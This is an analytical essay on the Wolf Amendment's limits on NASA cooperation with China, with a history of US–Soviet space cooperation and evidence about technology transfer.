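Section 526 restricts only "funds made available by this Act". Under Section 502, that money lapses at the end of the fiscal year unless the act expressly provides otherwise. Congress often gives NASA two years to spend its budget, in which case the restriction still applies to that money in the second year. It applies to new money only if Congress includes the clause in the new law.

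Wolf chaired the House subcommittee that drafts NASA's budget, so a spending bill was the natural place for his rule. Congress has to pass spending laws in some form, whereas it can ignore a separate bill indefinitely. Opponents could end the rule by keeping it out of one year's bill, but drafters tend to start from the previous year's text, so removing a clause takes deliberate effort. Congress has kept the amendment for fifteen years under leaders of both parties.

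NASA began fiscal year 2027 on 1 October 2026 without a full-year budget. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) had approved its bill for NASA and related agencies in May by 32 votes to 28, but Congress passed only a stopgap law. The law runs until 11 December and keeps NASA at its 2026 funding of $24.4 billion, according to Marcia Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). Stopgap laws normally continue the previous year's conditions as well as its funding, so the 2026 wording of the amendment still applies.

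In *What's Happening in Space Policy December 6-12, 2026* (2026), Smith expected the Senate's first vote on another stopgap to take place on 7 December. The White House was planning for one that lasted until the end of March, but Congress had not agreed on its length or contents.

### Two early disputes

Congress enacted the clause in April 2011, and the executive branch challenged it the next month, when OSTP's director, John Holdren, took part in talks with Chinese officials in Washington. The talks cost his office about $3,500. Justice Department lawyers defended him, concluding that the Constitution gives the president the authority to conduct diplomacy and choose who carries it out, and that Congress cannot use the budget to take that authority away.

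Wolf took the matter to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. In October 2011 the auditors found that OSTP had broken the clause and therefore also the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. They declined to rule on the constitutional argument and presumed the law was valid. Congress then cut OSTP's budget for the next year by about a third.

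The November 2011 law that cut the budget also introduced certification, which let officials lawfully hold some meetings with China without claiming that the clause was unconstitutional. No court has decided whether Holdren was right, and the question could return if a president wanted OSTP to hold talks that could not pass the "no risk" test.

NASA staff later applied the clause too broadly, although Holdren's office had read it narrowly. In October 2013, staff at NASA's Ames Research Center in California cited the law when they turned away Chinese astronomers who had applied to attend a conference on Kepler, NASA's planet-hunting telescope. Several prominent American astronomers said they would boycott the meeting.

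Wolf himself objected to the exclusion. He wrote to NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, that the clause restricted bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese companies but did not stop individual Chinese scientists from attending an international conference. Bolden blamed managers at Ames, and NASA reopened the applications.

The mistake is easy to understand, because the conference was on NASA property, where the ban on official visitors applies even to multilateral events, and many Chinese astronomers work for state institutes. Earlier that year, NASA had frozen new access to its sites for citizens of China and several other countries after Wolf pressed it about security. Wolf recalls in his 2026 foreword that his concerns also led to an investigation by the National Academy of Public Administration, which found a persistent failure to hold staff accountable for security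 violations.

In that atmosphere, a manager might have to answer to Congress for wrongly admitting a visitor, but would usually face no more than a complaint for wrongly refusing one. The Kepler case became public because the meeting was large and the astronomers were well known. Smaller refusals of the same kind would leave little trace, so no one can say how common they have been.

### What contact remains lawful

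The amendment now affects many university researchers who never deal with the Chinese government. NASA requires grant applicants to promise that neither they nor any partners sharing the grant will collaborate bilaterally with China or a Chinese-owned company. The law firm Ropes & Gray traces this promise to NASA's 2014 grant manual. The promise applies even when no money changes hands, so researchers can't avoid the restriction by following Frutkin's rule that each partner pays for its own part.

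NASA also counts Chinese universities as "China", which has some logic because the state runs most of them. But Ropes & Gray finds no direct support for this reading in the statute, and notes that NASA first put it in its guidebook for applicants in February 2021.

The select committee summarises NASA's public guidance, under which a researcher's employer matters and nationality does not:

| Activity using NASA money | Lawful without a certification? |
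|---|---|
| A paper whose authors all work at American or Chinese institutions | No |
| A paper that also has authors from other countries | Possibly, as multilateral work |
| Research by a Chinese citizen with no ties to a Chinese institution | Yes |
| Attending a large international conference, even in China | Generally yes |
| General scientific discussion with Chinese colleagues | Yes, unless it becomes joint work |
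| Using data that a Chinese organisation has made public | Yes |
| An agreement with a Chinese organisation to obtain data | No |

NASA's other rules can be stricter than the amendment. In September 2025 it restricted Chinese citizens' access to its buildings and computer networks as a security measure. A Chinese researcher whom the amendment allows to work on a grant might be unable to enter a NASA centre. American officials can still travel to China, but Section 532 requires NASA to report their trips and the reasons for them to Congress every quarter.

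The guidance leaves some cases open. In 2019 a researcher at the University of Houston published radar work with a defence laboratory at Xidian University, and the paper acknowledged data from Japan's space agency. The committee doubts that using publicly available Japanese data makes a joint American and Chinese project multilateral. It is also unsure how to treat the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, a Chinese-foreign joint venture affiliated with the British university but operating in China under Chinese law.

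These cases show a weakness in the rule, because the number of countries in a project is a poor measure of its danger. Work with a Chinese weapons laboratory might fall outside the amendment if a Canadian university took a real part in it, though other security rules might still stop the project. A two-country study of ocean tides would need a certification even if it had no military value.

NASA told the committee that it had issued fewer than 50 certifications since 2011, or about three a year. They covered conferences, bilateral meetings and some cooperation in science and aeronautics. The committee compares this figure with hundreds of co-authored papers that may have needed certification, and suspects that much joint work went ahead without it. The number may also be low because researchers and officials gave up on projects they thought would never be approved.

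Enforcement against universities depends largely on the promise they sign. If that promise is false, the government may be able to recover up to three times its losses under the False Claims Act. In December 2024 the University of Delaware settled a civil case over a NASA grant. The Justice Department alleged that the university had caused NASA to break the law by failing to disclose a professor's job at a Chinese university and his Chinese government funding.

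In his foreword, Wolf calls for much more enforcement, urging the Justice Department and NASA's inspector general to use criminal, civil and administrative penalties. He rejects the idea that false certifications are technical oversights. The committee is less critical of NASA, praising it for setting up a research security office and tightening its grant terms.

### The case for shutting China out

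People who want to exclude China base their case more on the kind of partner they think China is than on the design of any one project. The committee argues that China's civilian, commercial and military space programmes are deeply integrated and all serve the Communist Party and the armed forces. The Chinese government has a policy of joining civilian and military development, which it calls military-civil fusion, and has published a five-year plan for applying it to science and technology.

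Universities are part of this system. The committee points to the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities with close ties to the military, and to others that a state defence agency helps to run. A foreign visitor may not be able to tell which laboratories do military work. At Xidian University, the radar laboratory's sign includes the words "national defence" in Chinese but not in English.

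On this view, Chinese scientists could have peaceful intentions and still be unable to keep the military from getting what they learned. That is a serious objection to trusting a partner because it is civilian. But the Soviet Union did not clearly separate civilian and military space work either, and the United States docked with it without any obvious military loss. Fusion makes it more important to control what a partner can learn, but does not show that such control is impossible.

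The committee makes its argument about know-how to show how hard such control is. Supporters of scientific exchange often point out that most university research ends up in journals. The committee replies that a published paper is only the final product. Someone who takes part in the work also sees the failed experiments, the adjustments to equipment and the reasons for abandoning one method for another. Journals rarely print these details, and knowing them can save a competitor years.

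Cancelling a contract or stopping a shipment does not take back what foreign engineers have already learned. Basic research may later become the foundation of a secret weapons programme, and by the time officials classify the work, a foreign partner may already understand the hardest parts. This concern was familiar in Congress long before 2011, and the 1999 Cox Report had applied it to rocket failures.

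Apollo–Soyuz supports part of this argument, since the engineers had to tell one another far more than the docking gear required. But both sides shared information, and Frutkin expected the United States to learn more than it gave away. If know-how passes so easily between colleagues, Americans should also pick up some from Chinese engineers.

The committee does not accept that this makes the exchange worthwhile. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to cooperate, and asks them exactly what a Chinese partner contributed, whether an ally could have supplied the same thing, and what the United States did with it. These are fair questions, and vague praise for scientific exchange does not answer them. But a ban also has drawbacks, and its supporters should be able to show that it has kept China from getting something valuable.

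They complain that China uses the openness of American research without reciprocating. The committee cites the Chinese government's restrictions on foreign access to the country's largest database of academic publications, and adds that China tightly controls what foreigners can see of its space programme. An exchange on these terms would give China a relative gain even if the two countries appeared to contribute equally.

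One response would be to make access a condition of cooperation. NASA made direct telephone calls a condition of Apollo–Soyuz, and this worked because the Soviets wanted the project. The Wolf Amendment makes such bargaining difficult because NASA needs a certification before it can plan a joint project with China or negotiate its terms. Supporters of the amendment might answer that China would promise access and then fail to provide it. NASA could test this with a small project first, but under the present rule even that needs a finding of "no risk".

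Wolf's own reasons were moral as well as strategic. He had campaigned on human rights for much of his career and sponsored the International Religious Freedom Act of 1998. In his foreword, he lists China's human rights abuses alongside its secrecy and its efforts to acquire foreign technology. He calls it "unconscionable" to spend billions of dollars on research and then share the results with a government that might use them against Americans or its own people.

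Someone who thinks the United States should not reward a repressive government with money or prestige can oppose a joint project even if it would leak no secrets. Such a person would find a docking in orbit especially hard to accept, because its main product would be pictures of the two countries as partners.

The human rights argument is an example of linkage, which makes cooperation in one field depend on a rival's conduct in others. But the amendment is a weak way to change that conduct, because it sets no standard that China could meet to have the ban lifted, and the human rights test for a certification concerns only the officials NASA would meet. It makes more sense as a refusal to take part in something Wolf considers wrong, whether or not that changes China's behaviour.

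### The debate on repeal

Almost fifteen years after the amendment became law, the non-profit Aerospace Corporation and George Washington University's Space Policy Institute held a debate on whether to keep it. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* summarises the arguments. Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies defended the rule, and Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council called for repeal.

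Hart argued that the amendment is redundant because other laws already protect sensitive technology. His example was the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which require exporters to get a licence before sharing listed military and space technology with foreigners. These controls are more precise than the amendment because they apply to particular items and information, whichever country is involved. But they generally exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish, and the committee thinks valuable know-how escapes through this exemption. Repealing the amendment would therefore leave a gap, and Congress would have to decide whether that gap was dangerous enough to justify a ban on almost everything else.

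He also pointed out that Apple, Tesla and Nvidia all do business with China, and argued that the amendment no longer reflects this reality. Wolf would presumably answer that those companies spend their own money, while NASA spends the public's. That answer supports the moral argument better than the security one. If Chinese engineers can learn something useful from a private company, the Chinese military benefits regardless of who funded the work. Still, the risk of companies passing on useful knowledge is a poor reason to let NASA add to it.

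Hart's best argument was that modest civilian or scientific work could lead to diplomatic talks at a tense time, but the amendment prevents this by turning even a minor project into a major change of policy. The certifications show that small steps are possible, and Payload goes too far in reporting that the law has completely stalled talks between the two space agencies. But about three certifications a year, for everything from conferences to aeronautics, is very little contact between the world's two largest space programmes.

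The select committee answers that contact reduces misunderstanding only if both governments are open with each other, and that China is not. That condition may be too strict. The Soviets explained the Soyuz 11 accident reluctantly, and only after NASA pressed them, so their openness was partly a result of the project and cannot have been a condition for starting it.

The same history counts against Cheng's argument that comparisons with the Cold War are irrelevant because China, unlike the Soviet Union, does not value transparency. Soviet officials withheld launch dates, resisted direct telephone calls and gave conflicting accounts of Soyuz 15. They may have been more willing than Chinese officials are today to disclose what a joint project required, but American negotiators learned how willing they were only by working with them.

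Cheng made a stronger argument when he said that the Chinese military is involved even in civilian and scientific space work, including research at leading universities. This is the best reason for treating China differently from other partners, and Hart's appeal to export controls only partly answers it. Those controls depend on knowing what the technology is and who will use it, and the military's role in civilian work makes the user hard to identify. A supporter of repeal could reply that some projects involve almost no new technology, as Swope claims for a docking test, so the user's identity matters much less.

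Cheng also asked whether anyone was planning to take their own laptop or phone to China. Cyber espionage is a real problem for any working partnership, because engineers exchange files for years. But NASA allows its researchers to attend international conferences in China, where they run a similar risk. Visitors usually protect themselves by traveling with a clean device, and NASA could require the same for bilateral work.

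The debate has had little effect in Congress. Payload found no sign that members were considering repeal, and the leaders of the House and Senate space committees supported the amendment.

### Proposals to extend the rule

Some members of Congress want to make the ban permanent. In July 2025 Representative Daniel Webster of Florida introduced H.R. 4360, the *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Under the bill, "no Federal funds" may pay for the forbidden activities, whereas the current ban limits only money from a single year's spending act. The ban would then cover money NASA received through any law, and Congress would no longer have to renew it.

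The bill would also bind the National Space Council, which coordinates space policy for the White House. Agencies would have to send certifications to the House and Senate committees that oversee NASA's programmes and to those that write its budget. The exceptions would stay the same. The FBI would still advise and the agency would still certify, so the bill named after Wolf would not change the law to match his description of it.

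H.R. 4360 would make the ban permanent, which might help cooperation by letting Congress authorise a long project once and leave the permission in place. At present, an authorising law lifts the ban only if Congress passes it after the spending act that contains the ban. Because Congress enacts a new ban each year, an old authorisation could arguably lose its effect at the next renewal. But permanence would do more to protect the ban, because opponents could no longer end it by dropping a clause from a spending bill that had to pass anyway.

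The House referred the bill to its science committee. In June 2026 the Washington Examiner still described the amendment as a recurring provision of NASA's spending acts.

The select committee supports a different bill, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, which its chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced with Senator Jim Banks in May 2026. It would bar anyone working on a federally funded project from collaborating on that research with organisations on the government's restricted lists. Officials would have to consider what a partner does as well as which country it is in, and a listed weapons laboratory would still be barred if a Canadian university joined the project. However, the lists cover only organisations that officials have already identified.

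In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a much broader restriction in a draft rule on how all federal agencies award grants. According to the Washington Post, as cited in the Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), the rule would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to every agency and to all scientists with federal funding. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but it attributes these details to the Post. The draft drew nearly half a million public comments, and about 88 percent of the 50,000 that the Post analysed were negative. The stopgap law that keeps the Wolf Amendment in force also prevents the budget office from adopting the new rule until the stopgap expires.

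## The case that political relations decide

On a third view, political relations decide how much rivals cooperate in space, and the rules for joint projects matter far less than either supporters or opponents of the Wolf Amendment assume. Governments start joint projects when relations are good and drop them when relations worsen, so neither a clean interface nor a ban changes much.

The Office of Technology Assessment came close to this view in 1985, after reviewing nearly thirty years of American and Soviet dealings. It found that space cooperation had tended to follow overall relations, rising from frustrated attempts in the 1960s to a high point with Apollo–Soyuz, then declining until the space agreement lapsed in 1982. It also quoted the Soviet author Petrunin, who wrote in 1980 that such cooperation "depends on the general state of political relations".

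The 1972 space agreement fits this account well because it was one of eleven agreements on science and technology that the two governments signed between 1972 and 1974. Others covered housing and artificial heart research. It is much more likely that the leaders wanted agreements to sign than that engineers found a safe way to divide the work in eleven fields at once.

It is harder to show that design matters little. That requires looking at cases where cooperation failed despite good relations or continued despite bad ones.

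### The 1962 accords and Kennedy's Moon offer

In the early years, American officials tried to keep space separate from other disputes, while Soviet officials said disarmament had to come before cooperation. The Office of Technology Assessment traces the later change in the Soviet position to 1961, the year of the Berlin crisis and a break with the Chinese Communist Party. In February 1962, after John Glenn orbited the Earth, Premier Nikita Khrushchev wrote to congratulate President Kennedy and suggested closer cooperation. Hugh Dryden of NASA then negotiated with Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The talks stopped during the Cuban missile crisis in October, but NASA and the Academy had an agreement by December.

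The work was cleanly divided, since each country would launch its own satellites and send the other its data, but little came of it. The "cold line", a communications link for weather data between Washington and Moscow, was inactive for a long time before the Soviets began sending data over it. Dividing the work this way could limit what a reluctant partner gave away, but it couldn't make that partner contribute. NASA's negotiators concluded that the 1962 terms had been too loose, so when the Soviets asked for a general agreement in 1971, the Americans held out for specific goals.

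Kennedy made his boldest offer when relations were improving. In the summer of 1963 the American and Soviet governments set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. On 20 September Kennedy proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the two countries go to the Moon together. The Soviet government never took up the offer, and many members of Congress disliked it. That December Congress barred NASA from spending its new budget on a joint Moon landing with any other country without congressional consent, a restriction similar to the later Wolf Amendment. Kennedy was dead by then, and President Johnson's officials went back to proposing small first steps.

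Better relations were therefore not enough for a joint Moon landing. The first landing was the greatest prize in space, and a joint mission would have required the winner to share it. Docking two existing ships required much less of both countries, which may be one reason they could agree on it seven years later.

### Whether Apollo–Soyuz improved relations

If a joint project can improve relations, relations do not simply decide what happens to projects. *U.S.-Soviet Handshakes in Space and the Cold War Imaginary* (Jenks, 2021) treats Apollo–Soyuz as a catalyst for détente, the easing of tension between the two blocs in the 1970s. The publisher's summary of Jenks's *Collaboration in Space and the Search for Peace on Earth* also describes the flight as the start of an age of collaboration that led to the International Space Station.

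The docking talks were an early part of détente and gave the leaders something attractive to announce at their Moscow summit, but it is hard to credit them with more than that. Engineers agreed to work on compatible docking gear in October 1970, nineteen months before Nixon and Kosygin signed the space agreement at the summit. That order gives some support to the idea that space cooperation was a catalyst for better relations, but détente had already begun with talks on limiting strategic arms in 1969.

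By the time of the flight, détente was in trouble in the United States. In *Reds in Space*, a thesis on American views of the Soviet space programme, Ellis (2018) describes how President Gerald Ford tried to use the docking to defend détente. Soon after the astronauts returned, Ford went to Helsinki to sign a broad accord on European security. He told reporters that if astronauts could fit together such intricate equipment, statesmen had an obligation to do as well on Earth. But diplomats had been negotiating the Helsinki accord for about two years before the docking.

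Opponents of détente found the flight just as useful. Some likened it to the 1972 grain sales to the Soviet Union, which had pushed up American prices. Others contrasted the television pictures with the treatment of Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the exiled Soviet novelist, whom Ford had avoided meeting that month. During the 1976 election campaign Ford stopped using the word "détente", and that September Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, told him that relations with Moscow were "dangerously sour".

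The Office of Technology Assessment found little evidence that cooperation in space could bring about détente or substantially improve relations. Nobody can know how relations would have developed without Apollo–Soyuz, but a visible benefit should have lasted longer than fourteen months.

On the other hand, not every quarrel between the two governments disrupted the project. In October 1973 the United States put its nuclear forces on alert during the Arab–Israeli war. In January 1975 the Soviets rejected a trade agreement because Congress had tied it to emigration, and in April North Vietnam, which the Soviets had armed, captured Saigon. The engineers kept working throughout. By then both governments had spent a great deal of money and had publicly announced the launch date, so withdrawing would have hurt either one.

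### How the United States shelved Shuttle–Salyut

The planned successor had no such protection. In May 1977 the two governments renewed the space agreement for five years, and NASA and the Soviet Academy agreed to study a docking between the Space Shuttle and a Salyut station. The Shuttle could carry people and heavy supplies but could not stay in orbit for long, while a Salyut could stay for years. *Soviet Attitude Toward International Cooperation in Space*, Whelan's study for the US Senate, reports that the planners assumed a first flight in 1981. At a meeting in Moscow in November 1977, the Soviets handed over eleven proposals for experiments. Three more meetings were due in 1978.

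Ellis uses declassified papers to show that White House officials already had doubts. Brzezinski, now Carter's national security adviser, still worried about technology transfer. Frank Press, the president's science adviser, warned that the Shuttle was technically far ahead of what the Soviets could offer. Officials also considered using the prospect of a joint flight to win limits on antisatellite weapons, though the State Department doubted this would work.

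In March 1978 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviets were secretly testing their own shuttle. Brzezinski told Carter that he had been delaying the talks and saw little reason to cooperate when the Soviets had not even disclosed this programme. Press had already listed Shuttle–Salyut among the agreements the United States "could most easily do without".

That summer the Soviet government put two dissidents, Anatoly Shcharansky and Alexander Ginzburg, on trial. Press suggested postponing a Shuttle–Salyut meeting and hinting that the trials were the reason. Brzezinski liked the idea of pairing a postponement with a scientific mission to China, and in July Press led a delegation to Beijing that included the head of NASA. In Moscow, Vladlen Vereshchetin of the Soviet space council Intercosmos complained to the American embassy about "foot dragging" and said it was a double standard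 to court China while lecturing the Soviet Union on human rights.

The meetings never took place. Robert Frosch, NASA's administrator, told the Senate in February 1980 that the talks had been in abeyance for over a year and a half, so they had stopped around the middle of 1978. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 came too late to explain the project's failure, though it ended any hope of reviving a plan that the White House had already put aside.

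Most of this supports the view that politics decides whether rivals cooperate. The United States gave up the talks to protest against trials unrelated to docking gear, even though its intelligence officials expected to learn from the Soviets' long experience of keeping people in orbit. In June 1978 those officials approved a joint medical study partly because the United States might gain more from it than the Soviet Union.

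But the project also had problems that better relations would not have solved. The gap between the Shuttle and Salyut would have worried Brzezinski in any year. NASA's head of space science, Noel Hinners, wanted each side to provide about half the resources, and said that the experiments would have to compete with NASA's other missions. The cosmonaut Alexei Leonov, who had commanded the Soyuz in 1975, complained that the 1977 agreement was "practically no longer being carried out", but he first blamed delays to the Shuttle, which did not reach orbit until April 1981, and then only on a test flight. Above all, Shuttle–Salyut was still a study, so Carter could drop it without scrapping hardware or breaking a promised launch date. Nixon or Ford would have had to do both to cancel Apollo–Soyuz.

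### American instruments on Soviet probes

After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan's administration let the space agreement expire the following May. The joint working groups dissolved, and the State Department's policy was to finish existing projects without starting new ones. A Soviet satellite carrying monkeys flew in 1983 with four American medical devices aboard, because scientists had planned the experiments before the agreement ran out. Satellite search and rescue, which also involved Canada and France, continued.

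VEGA is a more awkward case for the political view. In December 1984 the Soviet Union launched two VEGA probes towards Venus and Halley's Comet. The Office of Technology Assessment describes three American instruments on the mission, although NASA had no agreement with the Soviets about it:

| Instrument | American scientist | Partner who brought it aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Comet dust counter | John Simpson, University of Chicago | The Max Planck Institute in West Germany, as part of a German package |
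| Nephelometer, for studying particles in the clouds of Venus | Boris Ragent, NASA's Ames Research Center | Hungary |
| Mass spectrometer for the comet's gas | John Hsieh, University of Arizona | Hungary |

The Soviet government did not officially recognise the American role, and the Soviet press either ignored it or denied it. The Americans described a maze of US agencies that had to approve their work, even though it carried little risk of technology transfer and every proposal eventually passed.

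NASA also helped with the navigation. The VEGA probes were to reach the comet about a week before Giotto, a European spacecraft that would fly much closer. VEGA's observations would show the Europeans where to aim, and NASA's antennas would help by tracking the Soviet probes. The European, Japanese, Soviet and American agencies arranged this through an informal group they had set up in 1981, and the plan worked in March 1986.

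Scientists from the two countries managed to cooperate when relations were close to their worst. Design made a difference here, if the word covers the terms of cooperation as well as docking gear. The instruments were small, neither government had to sign anything with the other, and a third country could take the credit. But the arrangement only worked on a small scale, and someone who believes that politics decides could fairly point out that scientists had to go through Hungary to do what they could once have done directly.

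France is a stronger counterexample. French and Soviet scientists had the most continuous and extensive programme of East–West cooperation in space science. In June 1982, six months after Poland imposed martial law and one month after the American agreement lapsed, the French astronaut Jean-Loup Chrétien flew to a Soviet station. French planners believed that the science and the open channel to Moscow were worth more than a symbolic protest. They also defined militarily sensitive technology more narrowly than the Americans did, and were more confident that sealed packaging would protect it.

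The French could be relaxed about cooperating because they were not competing with the Soviet Union for first place in space or in nuclear arms. In Grieco's terms, they had a lower k. Still, after the same events in Poland, the United States ended its cooperation and France continued. Bad relations stop a project only when a government decides to practise linkage.

### Why cooperation is easier to end than to restart

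Supporters of linkage in the 1980s wanted a response to Soviet abuses that was stronger than words and safer than military action, and many thought it immoral to carry on as usual. Few expected linkage to change Soviet behaviour. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, for instance, the United States broke off talks on extending a transport research agreement. Such protests are attractive to governments because the losses they cause are hard to see at first.

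Linkage has a poor record as a way to apply pressure. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a National Academy of Sciences study that found little conclusive evidence that signing or ending cooperation agreements had persuaded countries to change their policies. The Soviets had also learned to expect the Americans to resume cooperation before long, so they had little reason to give way.

The losses were real, however. American planetary scientists said that Soviet openness and data quality were noticeably improving when the agreement expired in 1982. Soviet laboratories had just begun to let the Americans in and show them instruments. Cutting scientific ties could even hurt the Soviet dissidents it was meant to support. Loren Graham, a historian of science who had taken part in exchanges, wrote in 1978 that dissidents felt safer because of their links to the West.

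The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that "it is easier to kill cooperation than to restart it". One government can let an agreement lapse, but both have to want a new one. Events over the next few years supported this conclusion. In October 1984 Reagan signed a joint resolution in which Congress urged him to renew the space agreement and to pursue a simulated rescue in orbit. In one version, an astronaut with a jetpack would fly from the Shuttle to a Salyut station and perhaps ferry a cosmonaut back. Reagan called parts of the resolution's preamble "very speculative", but he had made the rescue offer himself.

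Now the Soviets practised linkage. They gave no official answer and said that Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for defences against ballistic missiles, would be a serious obstacle to any major cooperation in space. In April 1987, five years after the lapse, the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed a new agreement in Moscow. Reagan had not given up missile defence, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted better relations with the West, so the dispute no longer prevented an agreement. The new agreement listed sixteen modest scientific projects but no joint flight by astronauts and cosmonauts.

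This is strong evidence that political leaders decide when large-scale cooperation can resume. It also suggests that they should decide before the expensive work begins. James Morrison of NASA told the Senate in 1984 that if a major project stopped halfway, the people and money would probably have done more good elsewhere. He wanted governments to let a project finish once it had started, unless relations broke down badly.

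### The openings to China before 2011

The United States and China never had a joint project to interrupt. In September 2006 NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, visited China, but he and his hosts did not agree on a joint mission. The following January the Chinese military destroyed a Chinese weather satellite with a missile, leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. American interest in working with China cooled, much as the political view would predict. The test was also a reminder of the close ties between China's space programme and its armed forces.

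Relations then improved enough for another attempt. In a joint statement in Beijing in November 2009, President Barack Obama and President Hu Jintao said they looked forward to more discussion of space science and a new dialogue on human spaceflight. They also welcomed visits by the heads of the two space programmes. Charles Bolden, Griffin's successor, went to China in October 2010, over the objections of Frank Wolf and other members of Congress. Bolden said afterwards that the visit had included no specific proposals for cooperation. When Hu came to Washington in January 2011, the United States invited a Chinese delegation to visit NASA in return.

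Three months later Congress passed the Wolf Amendment. Both presidents had endorsed closer contact, so their relationship cannot explain why contact ended. After the November 2010 elections, Wolf's party controlled the House and Wolf chaired the subcommittee that wrote NASA's budget. The case that political relations decide therefore holds only if those relations include Congress, as Kennedy's Moon offer had already shown.

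The slow pace of the talks between the United States and China also mattered. In the early 1970s, American and Soviet engineers had drawn up designs for their docking gear before Nixon reached Moscow, so he had a specific project to approve. Obama and Hu endorsed a dialogue, and after more than a year their officials had arranged one visit and planned another. When Congress passed the Wolf Amendment in April 2011, supporters of cooperation had no joint mission to defend.

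## Whether technology leaked through cooperation

The Wolf Amendment is based on the assumption that China could learn things from NASA that would strengthen its armed forces. This is hard to test because a harmful leak takes several steps. Someone has to pass on know-how that the rival lacks, the rival's engineers have to be able to use it, and the result has to make a military difference, such as a more reliable missile. Most of the evidence concerns the first step, and some of it shows only that people from the two countries worked together.

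### What the Soviets could have learned in 1975

Critics of Apollo–Soyuz called it a "costly space circus" and argued that a joint technical project was bound to give the Soviet Union American technology. By 1985, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, some experts believed that Soviet engineers had gained valuable information about command and control, learned about an experimental data relay that NASA used for the astronauts' safety, and seen how Americans managed highly complex systems.

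The claim about management is plausible, because organisation was a Soviet weakness. Design bureaus had competed for money and authority during the race to the Moon, and the Soviet Union had no single agency like NASA to settle their disputes. Soviet engineers who worked with NASA's Houston centre for several years would have seen another way to run a large programme. But NASA had been describing its methods in public since the 1960s, and returning engineers had no power to reorganise the design bureaus.

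During Apollo–Soyuz, NASA sent Apollo's signals through a satellite called ATS-6, which kept the crew in contact with Houston for more than half of each orbit. The Soviet Union launched Luch, its first relay satellite for crewed spacecraft, ten years later, in 1985. Soviet engineers may have learned something from ATS-6, but they evidently did not get a design they could quickly copy.

In 1980 the Congressional Research Service reported "no evidence to date of any harmful effects" on either side from a technological giveaway. The lack of evidence may reflect a lack of research. Five years later the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no technology transfer study that dealt specifically with American and Soviet cooperation in space, and it suggested a more thorough assessment of past projects.

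Experts still disagreed in 1985, partly because they had not settled on a definition of militarily sensitive technology. The Defense Department kept a list of critical technologies, but a National Academy of Sciences panel thought it needed drastic cuts. Experts also disagreed about what the Soviets could do with what they learned. Some thought that Soviet industry had trouble absorbing Western technology, so the United States could accept sharing a little sensitive know-how if it got valuable information in return. Others replied that the Soviet military could use a Western device even if Soviet factories could not reproduce it.

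Caution may also explain why so little technology seems to have leaked. American scientists and agencies knew that technology transfer was sensitive, and they censored their own proposals before formal review. Officials sometimes resolved objections by substituting less advanced equipment. The good record of such carefully chosen projects is weak evidence that larger or less guarded ones would have been safe.

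### Where the docking design went

The docking gear is the one product of the flight whose later history is fairly easy to follow. Energia followed it with a smaller version, with the three guides turned inward, for the Soviet shuttle Buran. Buran flew only once, without a crew, and never docked, but the Soviets also fitted the new gear to a module of the Mir station. NASA bought units from Russia and used them for every Shuttle docking with Mir and the International Space Station.

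In 2010 the International Space Station's partners published a common docking standard that drew on the Russian system for the final, rigid connection. SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which carries astronauts to the station for NASA, uses a docking system built to that standard.

China first docked two spacecraft in November 2011, when the uncrewed Shenzhou 8 joined the Tiangong-1 laboratory. The docking gear closely resembles the Russian design. China had bought technology for crewed spaceflight from Russia in the 1990s, but accounts differ on how much of the docking gear came from Russia and how much Chinese engineers developed themselves.

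The clearest transfer therefore went to the United States, which paid for a Russian improvement on a partly American idea. The design probably also reached China, and Washington had no say in that. Even with a clean interface, a partner can pass a shared design to a third country decades later. The military harm was small here, because latches and guide rings are of no use in a missile. Approaching another country's satellite can have military uses, but it depends mainly on navigation and control.

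### Rocket failures and the Cox Report

Governments had similar worries about commercial launches. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions disputes in Britain in the mid-1980s over using a Soviet Proton rocket to launch a satellite for Inmarsat, which ran communications links for ships. The launch would have required Western engineers who worked on militarily sensitive projects to work closely with Soviet engineers.

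In 1988 President Reagan agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American-made satellites, which risked leaking technology to China. In principle, the customer delivered a finished satellite and China supplied the rocket, so the two sides had to agree on little more than how to attach the satellite to the rocket and what forces it must withstand.

This division of work broke down when rockets failed. Failed Long March 2E launches in December 1992 and January 1995 destroyed two satellites built by the American company Hughes, whose engineers suspected the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during ascent. In February 1996, a Long March 3B carrying a satellite built by Loral, another American company, veered off course at lift-off and crashed near the launch site, killing people on the ground. Searchers never recovered the satellite's encryption boards.

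Insurers wanted an independent review before covering another launch on the same type of rocket, so Loral led a panel that included engineers from Hughes. Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance system. The panel questioned this explanation and pointed to other parts that might have failed. In May 1996 Loral sent the panel's findings to the Chinese without a State Department licence.

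Christopher Cox's committee published the declassified version of its report in May 1999. The committee alleged that Hughes had shown China how to improve its fairing, and that Loral and Hughes had shown it how to make the guidance system of its newest rocket more reliable. It also alleged that the companies had deliberately gone ahead without the licences they needed. The committee was more cautious about the military consequences, saying that the advice might be useful for future Chinese ballistic missiles.

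The State Department later brought charges against the companies. In January 2002 Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement, with $14 million as a fine and $6 million to be spent on complying with export rules. It neither admitted nor denied the charges, and the Justice Department closed its criminal investigation without prosecuting. In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had since bought Hughes's satellite business, settled 123 charges for $32 million and expressed regret for not obtaining licences. The settlements support the finding that the companies gave technical help without permission, but the government did not have to prove that any Chinese missile had improved in order to reach them.

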